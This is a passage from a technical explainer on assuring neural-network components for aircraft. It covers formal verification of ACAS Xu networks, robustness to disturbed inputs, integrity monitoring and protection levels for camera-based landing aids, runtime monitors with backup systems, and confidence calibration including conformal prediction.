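Solving a case can show that a property fails, as it did in those 47 cases, but a failure doesn't always mean the network is unsafe. In 2017, 35 networks failed the property that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-rated advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The property was too strict. A maker who relies on proofs therefore has to defend the choice of properties as carefully as the proofs.

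### How far the proofs reach

The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs, while a colour picture of 52 by 52 pixels has more than 8,000. Verifiers can handle some networks that process pictures, but often only for tiny disturbances. One set of questions in the 2026 competition concerns an indoor camera that moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025 degrees. Three programs settled 99 of the 100 questions. The result is technically impressive but of little use for an aircraft in turbulence, where a camera would move far more.

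Another set has 60 questions about a network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and nine programs answered them all. To make this possible, the designers added a second network that generates the camera picture from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The proofs then cover these four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. But they apply only to pictures that the second network can generate, and nobody has proved that it can generate every view of a real taxiway.

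Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the competition, eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. The winner did so only once. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, while aircraft computers round their results, so an answer very close to the boundary may change on the real hardware. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers eventually to supply proofs that another program can check, which would suit aviation.

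*NNV3* (2026) extends the method to limited changes in a network's weights, including those caused by hardware faults, so one analysis can cover both disturbed inputs and damaged memory. When faults affect several layers, it uses safe but pessimistic bounds. Another extension, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), calculates upper and lower limits on the probability that an ACAS Xu network gives an unsafe output. This is closer to what a safety target requires, but someone still has to supply the probability of each input.

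A different approach is to correct every error in advance. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, did this for simplified collision-avoidance systems that resemble ACAS X. The horizontal system has 40 networks, each covering a grid of 53,792 input combinations. They ran every combination and stored the right answer in a table wherever a network was wrong. In the best designs the networks were right at least 97 percent of the time, so the table stayed small. The networks and table together give the correct advice at every grid point. Real aircraft are usually between grid points, so the maker still has to show that the system handles those positions safely.

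### The disturbances nobody thought of

All three methods start with a list of disturbances, and a component can resist all of them but fail under one that isn't listed. The detectors that coped with rain but failed in low light show that this is a practical concern. D'Amour and colleagues found similar evidence in 50 copies of one network, whose accuracy on ordinary pictures poorly predicted their accuracy on altered ones. A proof covers only the inputs in its stated region, however many there are.

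The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists sensitivity to small changes in input as one reason test teams struggle to generalise from particular tests. It recommends involving testers early and using formal methods alongside physical tests. Combining the two methods is sensible because a proof can cover gaps between test points and a physical test can reveal that the mathematical description of a disturbance was wrong, although a disturbance left out of both will still be missed.

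One reply is to make the list of tests longer and more systematic by deriving it from the operating domain and including combinations of conditions, such as roll with poor contrast. This helps with foreseeable conditions, but it requires a good description of the domain, which is often missing. *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that studies of vision-based landing rarely describe their operating domain in detail and typically rely on private data or a single simulator.

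A maker's certification team could also measure the problem directly by keeping some kinds of disturbance secret from the developers, as it does with test pictures. If a detector hardened against fog, rain and blur also works in smoke and with a cracked lens, that is some evidence of general robustness. If it fails, the developers have probably trained it to handle only the disturbances on the list. The evidence is limited because the certification team can test only the disturbances it thinks of.

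The strongest reply is to stop relying on the component in unfamiliar conditions. The system would need to detect inputs unlike those in its tests and hand over to something else, and its maker would have to show that the handover works in time. Corruption tests are still useful because they show where to set the limits on its use. A tested list of disturbances and a way to switch the component off are probably enough for a supplementary alert, but it is hard to see how any list could be enough for automatic landing with nobody watching.

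### The price of robustness

Training a model on disturbed inputs can make it more robust, but it may then do worse on ordinary ones. In the study of drone detection in fog, training on both clear and foggy pictures improved average precision by up to 0.320 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the clear-sky score by 9.1 percent. Detection performance still collapsed in the thickest fog.

The figures that Ladner and colleagues give for networks that sort small photographs show a steeper price. They compare ordinary accuracy with certified accuracy, the share of pictures for which a verifier proved that no change of a given size could make the answer wrong. The permitted change is a number of brightness steps out of 255, applied to any or all pixels:

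| Permitted change | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Verifier ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | Standard | 84% | 66% | 7% |
| 2 steps | Wide | 85% | 60% | 14% |
| 8 steps | Standard | 57% | 35% | 1% |

Training a network for changes of 8 steps instead of 2 reduced its accuracy on undisturbed pictures to less than three quarters of the standard network's. A likely reason is that the network can't use faint details that a permitted change could erase, even when they would help it on an undisturbed picture.

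The wide network has higher ordinary accuracy than the standard one but lower certified accuracy. This may not mean it is less robust, because certified accuracy counts a picture as a failure if the verifier runs out of time. If every unfinished case were safe, certified accuracy would be about 75 percent for the wide network and about 73 percent for the standard one. On a harder set of photographs, the wide network did slightly better on both measures, so a larger network can sometimes reduce the trade-off between them.

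For an aircraft component, a drop in clear-weather performance from fog training matters most when the clear-weather score is close to its requirement. If fog training cut the braking network's recall in clear weather from 95 to about 86 percent, the network would miss its 90 percent requirement on most days to improve performance on the few foggy ones. The maker could use separate networks for clear and foggy conditions, but would have to show that the system chooses the right one. It might be safer to keep the clear-weather network and switch off the alert in fog, as long as the pilots know it is off.

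## Integrity: detecting dangerously wrong outputs in time

Switching off a learned component in conditions it can't handle only helps if something detects the problem in time. Satellite navigation has the same difficulty, because a receiver can compute a badly wrong position and display it as usual. Satellite navigation engineers have defined integrity in exact, measurable terms, and researchers are now adapting their methods to cameras.

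### Integrity in satellite navigation

The service definition of EGNOS, the European system that corrects and monitors GPS signals, is written for users whose lives could be in danger if accuracy fell below a limit and they were not warned within a set time. Four terms express this numerically, and the table gives their values for an LPV-200 approach, in which satellite signals can guide an aircraft down to 200 feet above the runway.

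| Term | Meaning | Value for an LPV-200 approach |
|---|---|---|
| Alert limit | The largest error allowed without an alert | 40 m horizontally, 35 m vertically |
| Protection level | A bound on the present error, which the equipment recalculates throughout the flight | Must stay below the alert limit |
| Time to alert | The longest allowed delay before the crew gets a warning | 6 seconds |
| Integrity risk | The probability that the error passes the alert limit without a timely warning | 2 in 10,000,000 per approach |

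The definition of the alert limit follows the Uganda Civil Aviation Authority. The alert limit values are from *SBAS CAT-I available in Europe* (Pintor, Seoane and colleagues, 2016), and those for time to alert and integrity risk are from the European Space Agency (ESA). All of them follow standards set by ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. The latest amendment to the relevant standard has applied since 26 November 2026. According to *Adoption of Amendment 95 to Annex 10, Vol I* (2026), a summary by Fiji's aviation regulator, CAAF, the amendment's purpose was to change definitions. The values should therefore still stand.

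In six seconds, an aircraft flying at 70 metres per second on a normal 3-degree descent covers 420 metres and loses 22 metres of height. En route, where the position only has to be accurate to 3.7 kilometres, an alert can take up to five minutes, according to an ICAO table published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications.

Integrity is a separate requirement from accuracy. An LPV-200 system must keep its vertical error below 4 metres 95 percent of the time. If its errors followed a bell curve, the standard deviation would be about 2 metres and the alert limit of 35 metres would be 17 standard deviations away, so ordinary noise would essentially never reach it. The alert limit is meant for faults, such as a jump in a satellite's clock, and a 95 percent accuracy figure provides almost no information about those.

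Pintor and colleagues checked EGNOS at 23 sites over about six months and found that the error never exceeded half the protection level. The data cover only about 2.5 million periods of 150 seconds, roughly the length of an approach. Even if all these periods were independent, the 3/*n* rule would only bound the failure rate at about 1 in 840,000, six times the permitted risk. Satellite navigation therefore also relies on a model of how satellites fail. Engineers can base that model on years of monitoring data, but they have no comparable record for neural networks.

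### Four possible outcomes

The equipment knows the protection level and the alert limit but not the true error. Comparing all three gives four outcomes:

| Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|
| True error below protection level, protection level below alert limit | Normal operation |
| Protection level above alert limit | Unavailable: the crew must use something else |
| True error above protection level but below alert limit | Misleading: the bound is wrong, but the error is still tolerable |
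| Protection level below alert limit, true error above it | Hazardously misleading: the error is dangerous and there is no warning |

The crew can recognize the "unavailable" outcome in flight but can't tell the other three apart, so engineers have to show beforehand that the hazardous one is rare enough.

*Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* (Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues, 2026) calculates protection levels for a simulated camera landing aid. The aid works out the aircraft's position from the four corners of the runway, as the Airbus system in the roll and contrast tests does. When another instrument supplies the aircraft's attitude (its pitch, roll and heading), the protection level at 2 kilometres from the runway is about 2.5 metres sideways and 6 metres vertically.

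Both are well within the LPV-200 limits, so the aid would be available. If its true vertical error were 3 metres, it would be operating normally. An error of 10 metres would make it misleading, and one of 50 metres hazardously misleading. If the camera also has to work out the attitude, the sideways and vertical levels rise to between 24 and 52 metres. The upper figure exceeds both limits, so the aid would be unavailable even if its true error were small.

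This example somewhat overstates the camera's performance. The better figures depend on knowing the attitude exactly, but an attitude error of a tenth of a degree would shift every corner in this camera's picture by about 13 pixels, while the simulated noise is only one pixel. Bruvik and colleagues also allow a risk of 1 in 100,000 for a single picture, while ICAO allows 2 in 10,000,000 for a whole approach. Using ICAO's figure for each picture would raise the levels by a little under a fifth.

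The camera is weakest at estimating distance along the approach. Even with known attitude, its protection level in that direction is nearly 140 metres, far above the 40-metre limit if that limit applies in every horizontal direction. However, on a 3-degree descent, 140 metres of distance corresponds to only 7 metres of height, so a regulator might reasonably set a looser limit along the runway than across it.

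### How the protection level is calculated

The method comes from receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), which satellite receivers use to check themselves. *Visual Measurement Integrity Monitoring for UAV Localization* (2019) describes RAIM's two functions as detecting a faulty satellite and calculating the largest error that the fault detector is not expected to detect. RAIM works because a receiver usually has signals from more satellites than it needs, so it can use the extra measurements to detect a wrong one.

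A picture of a runway has a smaller surplus. Four corners give eight numbers, a horizontal and a vertical position for each. The aircraft's position and attitude take up six, leaving two for checking. The calculation goes like this:

1. The network estimates where each corner is and how uncertain each estimate is.
2. The program finds the aircraft position and attitude that fit the corners best.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear from there and measures the mismatch, allowing for each corner's uncertainty.
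4. If the mismatch is too large, it rejects the picture.
5. If the picture passes, the program calculates how wrong the position could still be.

The last step assumes that one corner may be badly wrong in the worst possible direction, the one that moves the estimated position most while adding least to the mismatch. The protection level is then

PL = *g* × *λ* + *k* × *σ*

In the first term, *λ* is the amount of mismatch from a fault that the check would miss with exactly the permitted probability, and *g* is the position error the fault causes per unit of mismatch. The second term covers ordinary noise. In it, *σ* is the standard deviation of the position error, and *k* depends on the permitted risk. With the settings Bruvik and colleagues chose, *λ* is about 7 and *k* about 4.6. If *g* were 2 metres and *σ* were 1 metre, the protection level would be 18.6 metres, and three quarters of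 it would come from the possible undetected fault.

The protection level grows in proportion to the noise in the corner positions. A vertical level of 6 metres at one pixel of noise would reach the 35-metre limit at nearly six pixels. But the program relies on the noise that the network reports, so the level is too small if the network is overconfident. Using more points on the runway lowers the level. At 1 kilometre, the level along the runway fell from over 400 metres with four points to about 32 metres with twenty.

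### What tests on runway pictures show

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) tested the mismatch check on LARD, the earlier version of the public runway collection used in the roll and contrast tests. One typical failure placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No possible aircraft position fits such a runway, so the mismatch is large. The researchers then introduced the same error throughout their validation set, and the mismatch scores for the altered pictures were clearly separate from those for the normal ones.

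That result is encouraging, but Valentin and colleagues don't report a missed-alert or false-alert rate. Even if the check caught the error in all 1,261 validation pictures, the 3/*n* rule would show only that it misses at most about 1 in 420. That bound would apply to only one type and size of error, and a runway end misplaced by 20 metres would be much harder to detect.

The rates in the newer calculation by Bruvik and colleagues are design settings. The calculation allows a false alarm on 1 normal picture in 100,000 and lets the monitor miss about 1.2 percent of corner faults. The 1.2 percent follows from an assumption that the network gets each corner badly wrong once in 10,000 pictures. Bruvik and colleagues plan to measure the real rate on LARD.

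They also assume that corners fail independently, so two bad corners in one picture would be extremely rare. The misplaced runway end in the 2025 tests contradicts this, because it moves both far corners at once. The check happened to catch that error, but a protection level that allows for one bad corner doesn't cover it. When the attitude is unknown, four corners provide too few measurements to allow for two bad ones. Extra runway markings or a reliable attitude from another instrument would help.

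Measured rates are lacking partly because suitable data is lacking. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PASS*, point out that existing runway datasets consist mainly of separate images, while integrity research needs continuous sequences with the true position at every moment. The research also needs examples of failures, which nobody can safely produce at will on a real approach. Their simulator generates images from two cameras along with motion-sensor readings, and lets researchers add errors of known size. It is intended for integrity research up to Category III, the class of landings in the poorest visibility.

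PASS does not calculate protection levels itself. It scores how closely its scenes resemble real ones, but Zhu and colleagues don't present that score as a safety threshold. A miss rate measured in the simulator would still need confirmation from real approaches.

### Errors that fit the geometry

Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their consistency check gets weaker as the corner errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect a fault at all if they are perfectly correlated. For example, if the network picks out a parallel runway of the same size, all four corners will fit perfectly and the aircraft will line up with the wrong runway.

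Wrong reference data can have the same effect. If the stored runway is 10 percent too long and 10 percent too wide, the camera will estimate a distance of 2.2 kilometres when the true distance is 2, and the corners will still match.

Uncorrupted data and rigorously developed software, the other two senses of "integrity", do not prevent this. The standard that CAAF summarises uses a checksum on data for one type of radio-guided approach, and limits undetected errors to 1 in 2 billion for a block of data. But it warns that a wrongly published location for a radio beacon will cause position errors, and a checksum would not detect that mistake. Durand and colleagues recommend a digital fingerprint for every training picture and label, which reveals later changes but not a label that was wrong from the start.

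### Cross-checks against other sensors

A second sensor can detect camera errors that are consistent with the camera's geometry. Suppose a camera and an altimeter both estimate height, with independent errors whose standard deviations are 2 and 1.5 metres. The difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 metres. If the monitor alerts when they differ by more than 12.5 metres, ordinary noise will almost never trigger it, and a 20-metre error in the camera's height will go undetected only about once in 740 checks.

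This check covers only height. An aircraft lined up with a parallel runway can be at the right height, so the system would also need to compare its sideways position with satellite navigation or a radio beam. If two sensors disagree, the monitor has to use a third to identify which one is wrong, or declare both unavailable.

In *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026) prepared a camera system at Airbus for this kind of combination. They added an uncertainty estimate for each runway corner to an already trained network, so that other equipment can give uncertain corners less weight. The corner positions the network gives stay the same, which matters for approval because changing them might mean repeating the network's evaluation.

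Klushyn and colleagues also propose discarding the most uncertain points. If a landing aid uses only the four corners, discarding one leaves three, which give six numbers for six unknowns. These always fit perfectly, so the fit cannot reveal an error. Discarding a doubtful corner may therefore improve average accuracy but remove the protection against a second bad corner.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

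Another kind of monitor checks whether the component should be operating in the current conditions, regardless of its output. Ordinary instruments can easily check whether the aircraft's distance, speed and airport are within the declared operating domain. That domain may not list smoke, a cracked lens or an unusual runway marking, so the monitor also has to assess the image itself.

The network's own uncertainty estimate is a poor guide to whether its output is dangerously wrong. Valentin and colleagues warn that a network may be highly confident and badly wrong on inputs unlike its training data. One alternative is to run several separately trained networks and treat disagreement between them as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. Klushyn and colleagues mention this approach but don't use it, and their estimates apply only to conditions like those in the training data.

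D'Amour and colleagues' 50 copies of a vision network give a rough idea of how well disagreement between copies works as an alarm. Simply comparing two copies would miss about half the pictures of objects in unusual settings and raise an alarm on one in six ordinary pictures. The pictures were everyday photographs, and a detector designed for the purpose should do better, but neither rate is close to what a landing aid needs.

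An unfamiliar image also does not necessarily produce a wrong output. The network may handle new runway paint correctly and still miss a grey van on a familiar runway. Detecting unfamiliar inputs helps enforce the operating domain, but the system still needs a check for errors within that domain.

### The chance of an undetected failure

A failure goes undetected when the component gives a dangerous output and the monitor misses it:

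probability of an undetected failure = *f* × *m*

Here *f* is the component's failure rate and *m* is the share of its failures that the monitor misses or catches too late. Bruvik and colleagues calculate that four corners that each fail once in 10,000 pictures give a fault in about 4 pictures in 10,000. If the monitor misses 1.2 percent of these faults, an undetected fault occurs in about 5 pictures in a million. That is half the permitted risk, and the other half covers ordinary noise.

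The formula is appealing because two parts with modest reliability can make a highly reliable system. The example safety assessment by Durand and colleagues allows the runway detector to fail on 1 approach in 10,000, but allows a dangerously wrong aircraft position on only 1 in 10,000,000. Conventional equipment limits and monitors the network's output. If every detector failure could lead to a wrong position, those checks would have to catch at least 999 of every 1,000 failures.

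The formula is always true if *m* describes the failures that actually happen. It goes wrong when engineers measure *m* on a different set of failures. Suppose a component fails on 1 approach in 1,000, and a monitor misses 1 in 1,000 artificial faults. Multiplying the two suggests one undetected failure in a million approaches. But if low sun causes a tenth of the real failures and also blinds the monitor, the miss rate is about 10 percent:

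*m* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

The system then has about one undetected failure in 10,000 approaches, 100 times the estimate. Improving the monitor's detection of other failures would barely help, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from low sun.

It is hard to show by testing that such shared weaknesses are rare enough. To meet ICAO's limit of 2 in 10,000,000, the monitor in this example could miss at most 1 failure in 5,000. By the 3/*n* rule, its maker would need 15,000 real failures with no misses to show this, which would take about 15 million approaches. The maker must therefore test with artificial failures and argue from the design that nothing disables the component and its monitor together. A monitor with its own sensor makes this argument much easier.

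### Trusting the monitor more than the network

In its 2020 report, the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute group took this idea further. If nobody can verify a neural network to the usual standard, the maker can put the network inside a system that doesn't depend on it for safety. The group describes an arrangement with four parts:

- The learned component does the job in normal conditions.
- A monitor checks whether the aircraft is staying within safe limits.
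- A simpler backup can take over, perhaps with reduced performance.
- A switch, which the monitor controls, selects between them.

The maker develops the monitor, backup and switch under existing standards such as DO-178C. The monitor's development assurance level must match the severity of a failure in the function it protects. The monitor also needs independent sensors, power and computing so that a fault in the learned component can't spread to it. The learned component can then be less trustworthy than the function as a whole.

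The group concluded that such an arrangement could keep the aircraft adequately safe if it detects and intercepts bad behaviour quickly enough. The time to detect the problem, switch to the backup and let it act must be shorter than the time until the aircraft is in danger. A wrong estimate of the fuel in a tank may leave minutes or hours, while a wrong command to a control surface may leave less than a second.

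The detection time depends on how the monitor works. It can approve every output before the aircraft uses it, which stops errors early but delays each output, or it can check outputs in the background, which adds less delay but detects errors later.

This is probably the most practical route for early uses, especially where the learned component only improves something that already works. The group gives the example of a system that makes the ride smoother or saves fuel. If the monitor finds a problem, the flight may be bumpier or use more fuel, but a conventional system can still fly the aircraft.

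The built-in integrity monitor that industry raised in its 2021 slides for an FAA advisory committee would not be enough by itself, because the aircraft also needs a useful response to the alert. Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute members call this the steering problem. A satellite can point its antenna in a set direction, restart and wait for instructions, but an aircraft close to the ground has to keep flying. The backup must also work in every situation where it might take over. If several monitors raise alarms at once, the responses they trigger must not conflict.

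### Outputs with no simple check

The approach works best when safe behaviour is easier to recognise than the right answer. For example, an autopilot may use a network to identify other aircraft, while the monitor only checks that they stay a safe distance away. Many aircraft broadcast their positions, so the monitor can check distances without analysing images.

A truck on a runway may not broadcast any signal, so a monitor checking a "clear runway" output needs another way to find it. If a conventional detector could do that reliably, there would be little need for the network. The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute group recognised that some of the most attractive uses of machine learning are functions that conventional technology can't perform, and that these are also the hardest to monitor from outside.

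A statistical requirement doesn't help detect a wrong output at the moment of use either. If a classifier is right 93 percent of the time, a monitor can't use that figure to determine whether the current image is among the other 7 percent. The group considered having two or three learned models vote, but did not know how to ensure that they were independent enough.

For the obstacle detector, radar or a second type of camera might provide a partial check. Without such a check, the safety case must rest on the detector's measured miss rate and on the pilots, and the maker can't claim that a monitor makes the miss rate unimportant.

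### What false alarms cost

A monitor can avoid every dangerous output by always declaring the component unavailable. Integrity figures are therefore of little use without availability, the share of time when the crew can use the system. Bruvik and colleagues note that an overly cautious protection level preserves integrity but reduces availability.

A small false-alarm rate per picture can add up to a high rate per approach. At 30 pictures a second, a two-minute approach produces 3,600 pictures. If each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of a false alarm, about one approach in 28 will have at least one. The chance of a false alarm in any 15 seconds is about 45 in 10,000. According to ESA, the chance of losing the EGNOS approach service in the same period is about 1 in 10,000 in the core of its coverage area.

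The monitor could use some of the six-second time to alert to wait until several pictures in a row fail the check. This would add only a fraction of a second and remove most isolated false alarms, but not alarms with a lasting cause, such as worn runway markings.

Frequent false alarms can also weaken the protection a monitor provides, because crews may start to doubt all its alerts. Suppose a component is dangerously wrong on 1 approach in 10,000, and its monitor catches 99 percent of these failures but raises a false alarm on 1 percent of normal approaches. Only about 1 alert in 100 will be genuine.

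The harm from an unnecessary shutdown depends on what else the crew can use. In clear weather, the pilots can look out of the window. But Klushyn and colleagues present the camera as a landing aid that doesn't need ground transmitters or rely directly on satellite navigation, so crews may need it most when those aren't working. If the monitor then rejects a good position in poor visibility, the crew may have to abandon the landing and fly to another airport, which uses fuel and has its own risks.

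## Calibrated confidence: whether stated certainty matches results

False alarms can also occur when the landing aid's network reports too little uncertainty about the runway's corners, because the mismatch check then flags ordinary noise as a fault. Valentin and colleagues found their runway network slightly overconfident on validation images and suggested increasing every standard deviation by about 20 percent.

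Without that correction, if errors were 20 percent larger than reported, the false-alarm rate would rise from the 1 in 100,000 normal pictures that Bruvik and colleagues chose to about 1 in 3,000. At 30 independent pictures a second, about seven in ten two-minute approaches would have a false alarm, instead of one in 28. Ordinary noise would also exceed its share of the protection level nearly 30 times as often as intended.

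Overstated uncertainty makes the check miss more faults, but it also raises the protection level, so the main drawback is lost availability. Valentin and colleagues prefer slight underconfidence for this kind of system because they say it keeps the check more sensitive. That reason seems backwards, and the higher protection level is a better one.

### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if, for every confidence *p*,

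P(answer is correct, given a stated confidence of *p*) = *p*

Davis quotes a report on a US Air Force target classifier that was right 25 percent of the time but 90 percent confident.

Few answers share exactly the same score, so engineers sort them into bins. A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it. The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number:

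ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |share correct − average confidence|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 answers:

| Bin | Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 200 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Middle | 300 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| High | 500 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.04 |

ECE = 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.06

The formula treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike, although overconfidence is usually more dangerous. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that interpret satellite data, therefore also reports average confidence minus accuracy. Here, that is 0.81 − 0.75 = +0.06, so the model is overconfident. This difference can't replace ECE because it is zero when overconfidence in one bin cancels underconfidence in another.

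Wide bins are another problem. *Beyond Accuracy* uses 15 bins of equal width, and the top one runs from about 0.93 to 1. An answer with a confidence of 0.9999 falls in the same bin as one with a confidence of 0.94, so an aircraft maker who wants to rely on very high scores needs much narrower bins near 1.

### Calibrated but useless

Suppose a second model is also right 75 percent of the time but gives every answer a confidence of 0.75. Its ECE is zero, but the crew can't use its scores to tell right answers from wrong ones because they are all the same. Valentin and colleagues compare this to a forecast that gives the same chance of rain every day of the year. The model lacks sharpness, which means making predictions as specific as the evidence allows.

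Two other measures reward both calibration and sharpness. For a single score *c* per answer, with *y* equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, they are

- Brier score = average of (*c* − *y*)²
- Negative log-likelihood = average of −ln *c* for right answers and −ln(1 − *c*) for wrong ones

Lower is better for both. If every answer in the first model has its bin's average confidence, the two models compare like this:

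| Model | ECE | Brier score | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three levels of confidence | 0.06 | 0.164 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.75 | 0 | 0.188 | 0.56 |

Anyone choosing by ECE would pick the useless model. The other two measures favour the first one despite its overconfidence.

Negative log-likelihood penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 adds 0.81 to the Brier total and 2.3 to the negative log-likelihood total. At a confidence of 0.9999, it adds 1.0 and 9.2. Negative log-likelihood is therefore better at exposing the errors that worry a safety engineer, though one such error can dominate the total in a small test.

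### Confidence in a position

A landing aid outputs coordinates, so its confidence is given as an interval or region around each estimate. Coverage is the share of these regions that contain the true position, and it should be 95 percent when the stated probability is 95 percent. A region as large as the whole image would have perfect coverage, so the maker must also report the regions' size. Valentin and colleagues' network typically output a standard deviation of about 1 pixel, in line with its average error of 0.8 pixels.

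Klushyn and colleagues show that a correction can improve one measure and worsen another. Before turning to runways, they tested their method on networks that locate people's joints in everyday photographs. Average coverage error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage, at levels from 1 to 99 percent. Normalised calibration error sorts the predictions by reported uncertainty and checks whether the typical error in each group matches it. One of the larger networks gave these results:

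| Correction | Average coverage error | Normalised calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.025 | 0.154 |
| Rescaled bell curve | 0.060 | 0.081 |
| Rescaled curve with heavier tails | 0.002 | 0.077 |

The bell curve had poor coverage because the network made very large errors more often than the curve predicts. The landing system still uses a bell curve because the navigation software that receives its output is designed to take one as input. Klushyn and colleagues found that the curve fits errors in locating runway corners much better than errors in locating body joints, which is plausible because runways have a fixed shape and people's legs can block each other from view. But a coverage test that stops at 99 percent can't show whether the fit holds for the rarest errors, which matter most for integrity.

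### Producing and correcting the score

A classifier's last layer gives each class a number, *z*. A function called softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

score of class *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Raw confidence scores (*T* = 1) are often badly calibrated. Temperature scaling corrects them by dividing the model's outputs by *T* before converting them to scores, using the *T* that works best on labelled data kept out of training. If the outputs for "obstacle" and "clear" are 4 and 0, the raw score for "obstacle" is 0.98, and *T* = 2 lowers it to 0.88. Accuracy doesn't change because the top answer stays the same. For a yes-or-no detector, the ranking of answers by confidence also stays the same, so the correction doesn't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. A single *T* also can't fix a detector that is overconfident at night and underconfident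 by day.

Object detectors usually multiply two scores, one for whether the box contains an object and one for the object's class. Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) warn in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* that this product often overstates or understates the true uncertainty.

Other methods test how much the answer depends on the particular network. One is to measure the disagreement within an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks. A full Bayesian calculation would average over every plausible setting of the weights, but that takes far too much computing, so engineers approximate it. In dropout sampling, for example, the program runs one network several times on the same picture, switching off random parts each time.

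These methods take time. Klushyn and colleagues instead added layers that predict the uncertainty in a single pass, which raised a small network's median time per picture from 20.7 to 23.9 milliseconds on a graphics processor. An ensemble of five such networks without the added layers, run in turn, would take about 103 milliseconds, and the braking alert has only about 120 milliseconds for everything after the last picture. The added layers are faster than an ensemble but, unlike ensembles, aren't meant to react to unfamiliar inputs.

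### Conformal prediction

None of these methods guarantees that the stated confidence is right. Conformal prediction does, under one assumption. Suppose a camera estimates the distance to the runway, and its maker has 99 labelled pictures that played no part in training. To get intervals with 90 percent coverage, the maker does the following:

1. Run the model on the 99 pictures and record the size of each error.
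2. Sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Take the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *n* is the number of pictures and *α* is the permitted share of misses. Here that is 100 × 0.9, the 90th error.
4. If the 90th error is 40 metres, report every new estimate as plus or minus 40 metres.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and it will be among the first 90 nine times in ten. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, state the general guarantee, which assumes no ties for its upper limit:

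1 − *α* ≤ P(interval contains the true value) ≤ 1 − *α* + 1/(*n* + 1)

This holds for any model, however bad. A bad model just gets wide intervals.

The assumption is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the calibration pictures and the new one is equally likely. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that this is weaker than requiring independent data from one fixed source. It is still a strong assumption for an aircraft. If all the calibration pictures show clear weather, the first picture taken in fog is not exchangeable with them.

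The guarantee also holds only on average. Suppose nine pictures in ten are taken by day, with 95 percent coverage, and the rest at night, with 45 percent. Overall coverage is 90 percent, but for a crew landing at night, the interval misses the true value more than half the time. The maker can calibrate day and night separately if it has enough pictures of each. No method can give a useful guarantee for every individual picture without further assumptions, because each picture is practically unique.

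The coverage guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, and the maker has only one. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that actual coverage varies more between sets of 100 calibration points than between sets of 1,000. For a 90 percent target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 3 percentage points with 100 points and 1 percentage point with 1,000.

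Zouzou and colleagues applied conformal prediction to two runway detectors. A later step looks for the runway's corners inside the detected box, so the box has to contain the whole runway. The uncorrected detectors scored 97 and 98 percent on average precision, the usual measure, which only requires the box to overlap the runway enough. When the box also had to enclose the runway completely, they scored about 1 percent. Conformal prediction enlarged the boxes by an average of 7 to 12 pixels per side and raised the stricter scores to between 53 and 57 percent.

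That is a large gain for a small change to the boxes, but the coverage target was only 70 percent. Measured coverage was 74 to 77 percent, so about a quarter of the boxes still cut off part of the runway.

### Whether anyone can check 99.99 percent

By the 3/*n* rule, confirming a stated confidence of 99.99 percent takes about 30,000 independent, error-free answers in that bin. If only one answer in ten scores that high, the maker has to label about 300,000 pictures.

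Conformal prediction seems to need less data. For a 99.99 percent guarantee, it ranks the errors on *n* pictures from smallest to largest and sets the interval's width from the one at position 0.9999 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. With fewer than 9,999 pictures, that position is past the end of the list, and only an infinitely wide interval keeps the guarantee. With exactly 9,999, the width is the largest error in the set, so one wrongly labelled picture could make the interval useless.

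Even then, the maker's particular interval has a 37 percent chance of having less than 99.99 percent coverage, because the guarantee averages over calibration sets. Reducing that chance to 5 percent while still using the largest error takes about 30,000 pictures. The direct check takes the same number because the calculation is the same, so conformal prediction doesn't reduce the number of pictures needed to show that errors are rare.

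For a box, Zouzou and colleagues divide the permitted misses equally among its four sides, which raises the minimum number of pictures at 99.99 percent to 39,999. Their whole test set of 2,315 pictures could support a finite box at no more than 99.8 percent.

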